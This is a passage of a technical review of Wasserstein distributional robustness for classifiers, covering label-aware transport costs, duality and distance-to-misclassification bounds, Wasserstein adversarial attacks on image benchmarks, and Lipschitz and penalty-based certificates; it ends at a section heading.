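Many shifts of interest preserve labels by construction. When an attacker alters images but not their labels, pairing each image with its altered version gives a label-preserving coupling. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average size of the alterations is therefore an upper bound on W1. The true distance may be smaller, because a different pairing within each class may reduce the average distance between paired images.

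For W-infinity, a finite distance between labels would have the same effect as an infinite one as long as it exceeded the radius, because no single move may be longer than the radius. The choice matters mainly for W1 and other averages, where a finite distance can let the adversary change a few labels and stay within the radius by leaving most of the mass in place.

### A finite price for mislabelled data

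An infinite label cost has critics. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, train models to do well on the worst distribution in a ball around the training set. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, their ground metric is the one from the swap example:

d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x₁ − x₂‖ if they agree

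When κ is finite, the adversary in their worst case for a linear classifier can both move inputs and flip labels, within a total budget equal to the radius. For each unit of budget used, moving inputs raises the average loss by at most the size of the classifier's weight vector multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss. Flipping a training example's label raises the loss by the difference between the example's loss with the wrong label and its loss with the recorded one, and uses κ units of budget per unit of mass.

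The *hinge loss*, a common surrogate loss, is zero when the classifier's score is at least 1 on the correct side, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Suppose the weight vector has size 1 and an example has a score of 3 on the correct side. Its loss is 0, but flipping its label would raise the loss to 4. Moving inputs gains 1 per unit of budget and flipping this label gains 4/κ, so the adversary prefers to flip it whenever κ is below 4. Flipping a label raises the loss most for the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently.

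When κ is infinite, only the first option remains. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary training loss plus the radius times the size of the weight vector. This is a classical form of *regularization*, which penalizes large weights to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that classical regularization implicitly assumes the labels are exact, which they call "not tenable in most applications". They add that in regression, where the output is a number, an infinite cost allows only outputs that already occur in the training data.

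This is a good objection to an infinite cost in training, since a few mislabelled photographs can shift a classifier's decision boundary. The objection is weaker for a certificate. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. An engineer can subtract those 2 points from the reference accuracy once, instead of letting the allowance for wrong labels grow with the radius. Guarantees are also possible with a finite cost, and the same work includes linear programs that bound the misclassification risk of a fixed classifier. Such a bound covers label errors and input changes together, which is appropriate when the target may contain both.

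### A loss on labels inside the cost

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, put labels into the cost for a different purpose. They have labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and want a classifier that works on the target. This problem is known as *unsupervised domain adaptation*. Their cost is

α × d(x₁, x₂) + loss(y₁, y₂)

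where the loss measures the disagreement between two labels and α sets the weight of the input distance. A large α makes the inputs dominate the matching. As a default, Courty and colleagues set α to 1 divided by the largest distance between a source input and a target input. This worked very well in two of their three experiments, and in some cases tuning it gave better results.

Since the target labels are unknown, the method uses the classifier's predictions instead. It alternates between finding the best coupling for the current classifier and the best classifier for the current coupling, which spreads source labels to nearby target inputs. *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series* (2025) describes a version of this method that measures distance between neural network features and uses the squared difference between labels as the loss.

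In the swap example, this method would fail silently. The target inputs are in the same places as the source inputs, so the classifier that is right on the source brings the total cost to zero, even though it is wrong on every target example. Courty and colleagues prove a bound on the target error, but besides the transport cost it includes the combined error of the best single predictor on both distributions. In the swap, any predictor's source and target errors add up to at least 1, so the bound holds but is too large to be useful. The combined error also can't be calculated without target labels, so the bound explains when adaptation can work but can't certify accuracy.

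### Distances between labels

Sometimes the two datasets don't even have the same labels. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, wanted to predict which dataset would be the best starting point for training a model on another. One dataset might contain cars and the other dogs, so an infinite cost for different labels would make every such comparison infinite. They represent each label by the distribution of inputs that carry it, and define the distance between two labels as the Wasserstein distance between those distributions. For p = 1, the ground metric is

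dX(x₁, x₂) + W1(inputs with label y₁, inputs with label y₂)

In experiments, the resulting distance correlated strongly with how much training on one dataset helped on another. For instance, among several collections of small images, a set of handwritten letters was closest to the MNIST handwritten digits, and training on it first helped most on MNIST.

This distance does not depend on the names of the labels. In the swap, label 0 in the source and label 1 in the target both stand for "the inputs at 0", so the distance between them is zero, and so is the distance between the datasets. This suits transfer learning, where further training can teach the model the new names. But the distance cannot certify the accuracy of a fixed model, which falls from 100% to zero in the swap.

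The table applies each cost to the three shifts of the two-point source. It uses the ordinary distance between inputs, p = 1, and a label loss of 1 for different labels.

| | Classes swap places | Proportions become 60/40 | Both classes move to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the midpoint classifier | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Labels ignored | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Label-preserving metric | 1 | infinite | 0.5 |
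| Finite label cost κ | min(1, κ) | 0.1 × (1 + κ) | 0.5 |
| Input distance times α, plus label loss | min(α, 1) | 0.1 × (α + 1) | 0.5 × α |
| Distance between labels | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The metrics also differ in how much computation they need. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) describes the distance of Alvarez-Melis and Fusi as very demanding to compute, because every pair of labels requires solving a separate transport problem. For n data points, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi give a worst-case running time on the order of n⁵ log n. They offer a faster version that treats the inputs of each class as a Gaussian distribution, and prove that it never overestimates the full distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the comparison may be inaccurate, because a Gaussian captures only the mean and covariance of a class.

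The label-preserving metric makes the calculation easier, because each class is a separate problem. The running time of exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of the sample size. With ten classes of equal size, each problem takes about a thousandth as long as the original, so the whole calculation takes about a hundredth as long.

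## The exact worst-case accuracy in a Wasserstein ball, and searches for it

The worst accuracy in a Wasserstein ball is the most that any certificate over that ball can guarantee. For a model, a loss and a source distribution P, the worst-case loss at radius ε is

R(ε) = max of E_Q[loss(z)], over all distributions Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ ε

Here "max" and "min" include values that one can approach without reaching. With the zero-one loss, R(ε) is the worst error rate and 1 − R(ε) is the worst accuracy.

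There are too many distributions in a Wasserstein ball to search one by one, but a theorem from optimization reduces the problem to searching around each data point separately and choosing a single number.

### One price for movement

The theorem goes by the name of *strong duality*. For W1 it reads

R(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ max over z′ of ( loss(z′) − λ d(z, z′) ) ] }

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of distance. Inside the average, each source point z moves to the point z′ that maximizes the loss at z′ minus λd(z, z′). For other finite values of p, εᵖ and dᵖ replace ε and d.

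Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used duality to turn worst-case problems for certain losses into convex programs of finite size. Blanchet and Murthy and, separately, Gao and Kleywegt proved the formula for much more general losses and spaces. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state a version under two weak assumptions, that the loss is bounded below and that the transport cost from any point to itself is zero. The transport cost between different points may be infinite, so the theorem covers the label-preserving metric, for which the inner search runs only over inputs that keep the source point's label.

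One half of the theorem has a short proof. Take any Q in the ball, together with a coupling that turns P into Q at an average distance of at most ε. For any λ ≥ 0,

E[loss(z′)] ≤ λε + E[ loss(z′) − λ d(z, z′) ] ≤ λε + E_P[ max over z′ of ( loss(z′) − λ d(z, z′) ) ]

The first inequality holds because the average distance is at most ε, so λε is at least λ times that average. The second holds because the destination in the coupling is no better than the best destination. Every λ, even a badly chosen one, therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

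The other half of the result is that the best λ leaves no gap between the bound and the worst-case loss. For a given λ, an adversary moves each point to wherever the loss minus λ times the distance moved is largest. The points move less as λ rises, and at some λ the average distance falls from above ε to ε or below. If it jumps past ε, some points have two equally good destinations at that λ, and the adversary can split their mass between the two so that the average is exactly ε. This plan stays in the ball, and its loss equals the bound. If the average distance is below ε even at λ = 0, then λ = 0 is the best choice and a larger radius does not increase the worst-case loss.

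For a test set of n points, some worst-case distribution has at most n + 1 points, so the adversary never has to split more than one test point. Le and colleagues use this result, which they credit to Gao and Kleywegt.

The points affect one another only through λ, so with 10,000 test images and a fixed λ, the inner problem separates into 10,000 searches, each around one image. Choosing λ is then easy because the expression to minimize is convex in λ. Birrell and Shen describe each inner search as a simulated attacker generating an adversarial version of the original example.

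The same formula covers a fixed limit on how far each input can move. Birrell and Shen write this limit as a cost that is zero for any move of up to a distance δ that keeps the label, and infinite for every other move. Multiplying this cost by a positive λ doesn't change it, so λ drops out of the inner search, which then finds the highest loss within δ of each point. They also study softer costs, which are zero up to δ and positive but finite beyond it. An attacker can then move an input slightly farther than δ if doing so is especially damaging.

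The inner searches in the dual are still not easy for a neural network, because each one requires maximizing an irregular function of thousands of variables. With the zero-one loss, each search reduces to finding a single distance.

### Distance to misclassification

Under the zero-one loss, an adversary gains nothing by moving a point from one correct answer to another, or from one error to another. The only useful move takes a correctly classified input to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The *distance to misclassification* of an example (x, y) is the length of that move:

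r(x, y) = min of dX(x, x′), over all inputs x′ that the model misclassifies when the correct label is y

The distance from an input to the nearest error is zero if the model already gets that input wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, call this distance the margin. They count an input exactly on the boundary between two answers as an error, so that the nearest error is an actual point rather than a limit.

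At price λ, a correctly classified point has two options. It can stay where it is, with a net gain of 0, or move to the nearest error, with a net gain of 1 − λr. The inner maximum is therefore max(0, 1 − λr), and the dual becomes

R(ε) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P[ max(0, 1 − λr) ] }

Worst-case accuracy depends on the model only through the distribution of the distance r. Two models with the same distribution of r therefore have the same worst-case accuracy, even if they differ in other ways.

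For a finite test set in which example i has probability pᵢ, Ho-Nguyen and Wright rewrite the dual as a problem of filling a knapsack. Let vᵢ be the mass that the adversary moves from example i to its nearest error. The adversary maximizes the sum of the vᵢ, where each vᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, subject to

Σ rᵢ vᵢ ≤ ε

In a knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. In the fractional version, one may pack part of an item. Here every unit of mass moved adds one unit of error, and only the distance it has to travel varies. The best plan is therefore to move the nearest examples first until the budget runs out, moving only part of the last one if the budget does not cover all of it.

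### Ten photographs

Suppose a test set has ten equally weighted photographs, and the ground metric allows only changes of exposure, measured in stops. The photographs' distances to misclassification are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5 stops. The model already misclassifies the first photograph, so its accuracy is 90%.

Let the W1 radius be 0.1. Each photograph carries a tenth of the probability, so moving all its mass adds a tenth of its distance to the W1 distance. The first four correct photographs add 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, for a total of exactly 0.1. Together with the photograph that was wrong from the start, five of the ten are wrong, so the worst-case accuracy is 50%.

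If the limit applies to each photograph separately, as with W-infinity, only the photograph at distance 0.1 can reach an error, so the worst-case accuracy is 80%.

The dual confirms the first figure. At λ = 2.5, the budget term λε is 0.25. The values of max(0, 1 − 2.5r) are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first four photographs and zero for the other six, so their average is also 0.25. The two terms add up to an error rate of 0.5. Any λ gives an upper bound on the error, and the plan above reaches this one, so the worst-case error rate is exactly 0.5.

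Every λ from 2 to 2.5 gives an error rate of 50%. Multipliers outside this range give weaker bounds, such as 57% at λ = 1 and 65% at λ = 5. The best multiplier is the rate at which accuracy falls as the radius grows, and at this radius that rate changes from 2.5 to 2 per stop. The last photograph that the adversary could turn into an error was 0.4 stops from one, so the error rate was rising by 1/0.4 = 2.5 per stop. The next photograph is 0.5 stops from an error, so with a slightly larger radius the error rate would rise by 1/0.5 = 2 per stop.

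The same ten distances give the worst-case accuracy at any radius. For W2, moving a photograph adds a tenth of its squared distance to a total that can't exceed ε².

| Radius in stops | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 63.3% | 76.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 64.4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 33.8% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 14.2% | 25.9% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 10.2% | 40% |

Accuracy rises from left to right in every row below the first, because a ball of fixed radius shrinks as p rises. The W1 column reaches zero at a radius of 0.6, the average of the ten distances, because a W1 ball of that radius is just large enough to allow every photograph to be moved to an error.

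An ordinary shift of the same size may reduce accuracy much less. Suppose photographs are misclassified only when they are too dark, and stay misclassified as they get darker. If every photograph darkens by 0.1 stops, the average movement is 0.1 and accuracy falls to 80%. If a tenth of the photographs, chosen at random, darken by a full stop, the average movement is again 0.1 and the expected accuracy is 83%. Accuracy falls to the worst case of 50% only if the shift changes the photographs nearest to an error, each by just enough to cause one.

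### The examples nearest to an error

A model can have a large average distance to misclassification and still have a poor worst case. Suppose a second model also gets one photograph in ten wrong, but the other nine are all two thirds of a stop from an error, so the average is still 0.6 stops. At a W1 radius of 0.1, the adversary can move only 15% of the mass, so the worst-case accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for the first model.

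What matters is the average over the nearest examples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove, generalizing a result by Xie, that the worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when

ρ × (average distance of the nearest share ρ of the data) ≥ ε

They express this through *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. In the ten photographs, the nearest half have an average distance of 0.2 stops, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which matches a worst-case error of 50% at a radius of 0.1. To guarantee 70% accuracy at the same radius, the nearest three photographs would need an average distance of at least a third of a stop, but their average is 0.1.

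Ho-Nguyen and Wright wanted to use worst-case error to train classifiers as well as evaluate them. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error at a small enough radius makes the fewest possible errors on the training set. Among classifiers that do so, it also has the largest margin, which is the shortest distance any correctly classified example must move to be misclassified. Training with a fixed limit on how far each input can move lacks this second property, because once every example is farther from an error than the limit, widening the margin further does not improve the training objective.

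A real source distribution usually has examples at every distance, including some extremely close to an error. Le and colleagues credit Yang and Gao (2022) with relating the effect of the radius to the density of data near the decision boundary. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that, for small t, a share g × t of the data is correctly classified but lies within a distance t of an error. Moving all of it costs g × t²/2 on average. An adversary with a W1 budget of ε can therefore reach out to t = √(2ε/g), and accuracy falls by

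g × t = √(2gε)

If each input can move by at most ε, accuracy falls by only gε. Suppose 5% of the photographs lie within 0.1 stops of an error, so that g = 0.5 per stop, and the density stays constant out to 0.2 stops. At a radius of 0.01 stops, the W1 adversary then lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points and the W-infinity adversary by half a point. Cutting the W1 radius to a quarter only halves the loss. Even a very small W1 radius can therefore allow a large loss of accuracy in a model that loses almost none when all its inputs change by up to that distance.

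On a finite test set, the worst-case error at first rises linearly, with a slope of 1 divided by the smallest non-zero distance. As the test set grows, this distance shrinks and the initial slope steepens, which is how the straight line approaches the square root.

### Linear classifiers, where the distance has a formula

For one class of models, the whole calculation is exact and cheap. A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b and answers with its sign. Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the distance to misclassification under the label-preserving metric as

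r(x, y) = max(0, y(w·x + b)) / ‖w‖*

The numerator is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. The denominator is the *dual norm* of the weights, the fastest rate at which the score can change per unit of input distance. Suppose there are two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and an example's score is 2 on the correct side. If the ground metric is Euclidean distance, the score can change by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit, so r = 2/5 = 0.4. If the distance is the largest change to either input, both inputs can change by a full unit at once, so the rate is 3 + 4 = 7 and r = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

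With these distances, one can sort the test examples and apply the greedy rule to get the exact worst-case accuracy around the test set. The formula also gives a training method, because the multiplier in the dual can be absorbed into the scale of the weights. The problem becomes the minimization of

ε‖w‖* + average *ramp loss*

where the ramp loss is 1 for every wrong answer, falls in a straight line as the score rises from 0 to 1 on the correct side, and is zero beyond that. The hinge loss, by contrast, keeps growing as an example goes further onto the wrong side. A single mislabelled example can therefore add any amount to the hinge loss but at most 1 to the ramp loss. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments on data with mislabelled points, the ramp loss was the more robust of the two. It is not convex, so a descent method could in principle stop at a poor solution. In their tests, standard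 methods nevertheless appeared to reach the global minimum, and they prove for a certain class of symmetric distributions that there is no other place to stop.

### Why searches on neural networks cannot certify

Nobody has a comparable formula for neural networks. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, is linear within each of many regions of the input space. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and the nearest error could be in any of them. Deciding whether such a network makes any error within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Chu calls the worst-case loss intractable to compute in general.

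One can still search for errors. If a search finds a misclassified input at a distance of 0.3, the nearest error is at most 0.3 away, but the search may have missed a closer one. Distances found this way may therefore be too large but are never too small. (If a search finds no error, the distance counts as infinite.) Using these distances in the knapsack can overestimate the budget the adversary needs, so the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy and not a certificate.

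In the ten-photograph example, suppose a search finds an error for every photograph, but always at twice the true distance. At a W1 radius of 0.1, it would give a worst-case accuracy of 63.3%, but the true figure is 50%. Suppose also that a proof guarantees a distance of at least half the true one for every photograph. Putting these guaranteed distances into the knapsack gives a certified accuracy of 33.8%. Both figures are in the table above, because doubling every distance has the same effect as halving the radius, and vice versa. The true accuracy lies between these two bounds, and we need both to know how much uncertainty remains.

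### An attack that moves all the images together

When the limit applies to the average change across images, an attacker has to decide how to divide the budget among them. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, by Bai and colleagues, introduced an early attack that does this. It adapts projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises a surrogate loss fastest and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. Here, the permitted set is a Wasserstein ball around the whole test set.

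The choice of surrogate loss matters more here than it does under a fixed limit. A common one, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), is computed from logits, the network's raw scores for the classes. It takes the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and flips the sign. The loss is negative for a correct answer and positive for a wrong one, and it can keep rising after the image has been misclassified. This does no harm under a fixed limit, where each image has its own budget, but under an average limit, pushing a misclassified image further uses up budget that could have turned another image into an error.

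Bai and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for every misclassified image. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) explains that this *rectified* DLR loss leaves such images unaffected, so the attacker can use its budget on images the model still classifies correctly. This brings the surrogate closer to the zero-one loss, which also doesn't increase when a misclassified image is perturbed further.

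Their results for W2 measure the distance between two images by the largest change to any pixel value, where one pixel level is 1/255. A network by Dai and colleagues kept 94.7% of its clean accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255 and 88.4% at 4/255. A network by Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept 90.5% and 80.7% at the same radii. Bai and colleagues also give bounds on these ratios, which for the first network at 4/255 are 84.8% and 89.8%. The lower bound is not a certificate, because their approach relies on a first-order approximation, as Chu points out. The approximation treats the loss as a straight line near each image and holds only as the radius shrinks to zero.

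### Finding candidates first, then weighing them

The *Wasserstein distributional attack* of Le and colleagues (October 2025, revised October 2026) has two stages. The first collects candidate inputs for each test image, including the original, and the second divides the image's probability among them. The earlier attack used one altered version of each image and gave it all of that image's probability.

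For the first stage, they can use the output of any existing attack, or a search of their own that aims for the nearest error. It works as follows for a correctly classified image:

1. Pick the strongest rival labels: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet.
2. For each rival, change the image in small steps that raise the rival's score relative to the correct label's score as fast as possible.
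3. At the first error, go back and forth between the last correct image and the first wrong one, halving the gap eight times, to find a point just across the boundary.
4. Keep the closest error found for any rival.

Each step is a quarter of the radius, and the search takes at most 16 steps, so it goes no farther than four times the radius. At a radius of 8/255, a step changes each value by two levels, and the eight halvings reduce the remaining gap to less than a hundredth of a level.

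The second stage is a *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software can solve exactly. It chooses how much probability mass to send from each image to each of its candidates so as to maximize the error rate. The masses for one image must add up to its original probability, and the average p-th power of the distance must not exceed ε^p. When each image has only one wrong candidate, the program is the knapsack problem above, with estimated distances in place of the true ones. Le and colleagues maximize the error rate itself because, as they prove, a surrogate such as cross-entropy can rank two models in the wrong order.

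For W-infinity, the weights make no difference. The radius limits each image's movement separately, so the worst case moves each image to a misclassified candidate within the radius, if there is one.

They tested 18 models from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers and their robustness results. The ground metric was again the largest change to any pixel value, with labels held fixed. The tests used all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and 5,000 validation images from ImageNet. The table gives the results for one ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network, on each dataset. Each entry is the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks found.

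| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| W-infinity | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| W2 | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |
| W1 | 12.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, limiting the average change across images instead of the change to each image lowers the accuracy found from 55.54% to 12.89%. Under W1, the attack has an average budget of eight levels per image and turns a further 71.7% of the test mass into errors. This doesn't take drastic changes, since even if the whole budget goes to these images, they change by only about 11 levels on average.

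The new search found the lowest W2 accuracy on all 18 models, but other attacks did better in some settings. At W-infinity on the three ResNet-18 models, AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, gave the lowest accuracy, though it took 104 minutes on CIFAR-10 against 4 minutes for the new search. For W1, candidates from Bai and colleagues' attack brought accuracy to zero on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the new search reached only 2.03% and 1.30%. This is probably because the new search covers only points within four times the radius. The older attack limits only the average movement, so it can move a few images farther. Under W1, these longer moves are useful once all the images that need less movement are misclassified.

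### How much the weights add

Le and colleagues also ran Bai and colleagues' original attack, which puts all of an image's mass on one altered version. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at W2, accuracy under this attack was 46.71%. It fell to 31.42% when they used candidates from the same attack and optimized the candidates' weights. The same change lowered accuracy from 14.52% to 8.14% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.26% to 8.29% on ImageNet.

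The linear program accounts for only part of these drops. The second version also had more candidates to choose from, because Le and colleagues ran the attack at four times the radius as well, then used repeated halving to move each error back towards the original image. In a separate test over four existing attacks, the halving alone lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points under W1 and W2. This is expected from the knapsack problem, because an attack designed for a fixed limit does not need to stop at the decision boundary, so its errors are often farther away than necessary. Under an average limit, any unnecessary distance reduces the number of other images the attacker can move.

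Le and colleagues briefly describe another approach, Partial Sinkhorn, by Bertolace and colleagues (2026). It attacks under a label-preserving W1 budget but adds an entropy term that favours transport plans that spread mass over many destinations.

### Larger networks, and a change of order

Networks with better defences lose less accuracy, but the gap between the two kinds of limit remains. The strongest CIFAR-10 model in the tests, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The lowest accuracy found was 73.82% under W-infinity, 42.57% under W2 and 28.53% under W1. On ImageNet, a large Swin transformer with a clean accuracy of 78.62% fell to 16.41% under W1 at half the radius.

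A model's rank can also depend on the kind of limit. On CIFAR-10, a network by Wang and colleagues was more accurate under the fixed limit than a smaller one by Xu and colleagues (70.84% against 65.84%), but less accurate under W1 (24.87% against 27.69%). This can happen if the smaller network has more images within eight levels of an error but fewer within one or two. All four figures are upper bounds, so a better attack could still reverse the W1 ranking. Even so, accuracy under a fixed limit is a poor guide to accuracy under an average one.

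An upper bound on worst-case accuracy can't certify a model, but it limits the accuracy that a valid certificate can guarantee. The attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 found a distribution within a W1 distance of 8/255 of the test set on which the model is right 12.89% of the time, so no valid certificate for this model can guarantee more than that over the same ball. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the attack found an accuracy of 0.00%, so no valid certificate for the attacked models can guarantee a higher accuracy at these radii.

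## Certificates from limits on how fast the loss can change

To certify that a model's worst-case accuracy is high, we need a limit on how much the loss can increase under any distribution in the ball. Attacks can't provide this limit, because they can only show that worst-case accuracy is low. The simplest such limit comes from bounding how fast the loss can change.

Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between any two examples with the same label. The smallest such L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss. Take a target distribution Q at a finite distance from the source P, and pair source points z with target points z′ by the optimal coupling. Then

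E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = E[ loss(z′) − loss(z) ] ≤ L × E[ d(z, z′) ] = L × W1(P, Q)

The worst-case loss over a W1 ball of radius ε is therefore at most E_P[loss] + Lε. The same bound holds over a Wp ball of radius ε for any p > 1, because that ball lies inside the W1 ball.

For example, let the loss be *cross-entropy*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose its average on the source photographs is 0.05 and it changes by at most 0.3 per stop of exposure. Within a radius of 0.5 stops, the average cross-entropy is at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2.

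If the ground metric is an ordinary distance, no better bound can follow from L and the radius alone. The reason is *Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality*:

W1(P, Q) = max of { E_Q[f] − E_P[f] }, over all functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

The calculation above shows that the right-hand side can't exceed W1, and the theorem adds that some f reaches it. In the first worked example, the best f is simply the position on the scale in stops, which is why the difference between the means was equal to W1 there. (The label-preserving metric is an ordinary distance within each class, so the theorem applies class by class.)

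The Lipschitz bound is also a special case of the strong duality in the previous section, with the multiplier λ set to L. Moving a point then raises its loss by no more than the penalty the dual formula subtracts for the move. Leaving every point in place is therefore optimal, and the formula reduces to Lε plus the average loss on the source.

### Why L is huge for deep networks and infinite for errors

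A network applies its layers one after another, so if layer k stretches distances by a factor of at most Lₖ, the whole network stretches them by at most the product of these factors. A ReLU never stretches a distance, so for a plain network of linear layers separated by ReLUs, Chu obtains the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a constant of 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. With L = 1,024 and an average loss of 0.05 on the source, the bound reaches 0.2 at a radius of only 0.00015.

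The product is a valid constant but usually far too large, because the layers rarely stretch the same directions. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, yet together they leave every distance unchanged. Even the exact constant is set by the steepest point in the input space, which may be far from any photograph.

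The zero-one loss has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. No other argument can bound the loss of accuracy by Lε either. As the previous section showed, accuracy in a small W1 ball can fall in proportion to √ε, which exceeds Lε for any L when ε is small enough. A Lipschitz certificate therefore has to bound a surrogate loss, and that bound can then be used to derive one on the error rate.

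Some surrogates are unsuitable too. In regression, the squared error grows faster the farther an input moves, so it has no finite L, and over a W1 ball its worst case is infinite. Suppose the prediction of a linear model can change by up to 3 per unit of input distance. Moving a share m of the data a distance ε/m costs ε on average, and for small m it raises the mean squared error by about m × (3ε/m)² = 9ε²/m, which grows without limit as m shrinks. The worst case becomes finite at p = 2, where the cost of a move also grows with the square of the distance. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, give the exact worst case for every p from 2 upwards when the outputs stay fixed. For p = 2 it is

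( root-mean-square error + ε‖w‖* )²

where ‖w‖* is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change. With a root-mean-square error of 2, a rate of 3 and a radius of 0.1, the mean squared error can rise from 4 to 5.29 and no further.

### Choosing the price of movement instead of the radius

A squared cost also helps with neural networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the dual formula, which for W2 and fixed labels gives, for every λ ≥ 0,

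worst-case loss ≤ λε² + E_P[ max over x′ of ( loss(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖² ) ]

Other work fixes the radius and looks for the best λ, but Sinha and colleagues fix λ because whether the inner problem can be solved depends on it. This means they can't control the radius.

For a typical network and a small λ, the function inside the maximum has many peaks, and a search can stop at the wrong one. A large λ can remove all but one if the loss is *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by at most S per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the loss then has a second derivative of at most S, while the penalty has a second derivative of 2λ. If λ is greater than S/2, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak. Gradient ascent from the original image finds this peak quickly, because each step cuts the remaining error by a constant factor. (Sinha and colleagues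 scale the cost so that the threshold for λ is S.) A penalty proportional to plain distance would not help, because its second derivative is zero along any ray from the original image and so cannot offset the curvature of the loss.

As an invented example, suppose that darkening any photograph by t stops changes its loss to 0.1 + 0.2t + 0.5t². The second derivative is 1, so λ must exceed 0.5. The table shows how far the inner search moves each photograph, the penalised maximum it finds, and the resulting bounds at two W2 radii.

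| λ | Move in stops | Penalised maximum | Bound at ε = 0.2 | Bound at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no limit | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.178 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.107 | 0.187 | 0.607 |
| Exact worst case | | | 0.160 | 0.325 |

Every finite entry is a valid bound. Each λ gives the exact worst case at one radius, which is the root-mean-square distance that the inner search moves the photographs. Sinha and colleagues call the corresponding average transport cost the achieved level of robustness. A larger λ makes the search easier but moves the photographs less, so the bound is exact only at a smaller radius and becomes loose beyond it.

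Sinha and colleagues also use this search to train the model. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, moves it to the approximate peak of the penalised loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. They prove that for a smooth loss and a large enough λ, this converges at the same rate as ordinary training, though they report that it takes 5 to 10 times as long. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so they use exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the sharp corner with a smooth curve.

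### A bound for the whole population

In practice P is unknown, and one can calculate the average only over a sample of n examples. For a bounded loss, Sinha and colleagues prove that with high probability

worst-case loss around the true source ≤ λε² + sample average of the penalised maximum + error term

The inequality holds for every radius, every λ and every setting of the model's weights at once, so it covers weights chosen using the same data. But it includes an error term that grows with the richness of the model class. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the square root of the number of weights, and modern networks have many more weights than training examples. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications.

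Applying duality directly to a test set gives a bound with no error term, but the ball is centred on the test examples and not on the distribution they came from. For a finished model, the bound can be extended to a ball centred on that source distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and M, so does the penalised maximum, and if λ was chosen without looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of the penalised maximum over the test examples. With 10,000 independent test examples, adding about 1.2% of M to the bound makes it hold around the source distribution with 95% confidence, however many weights the model has.

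### Experiments with two rings and with digits

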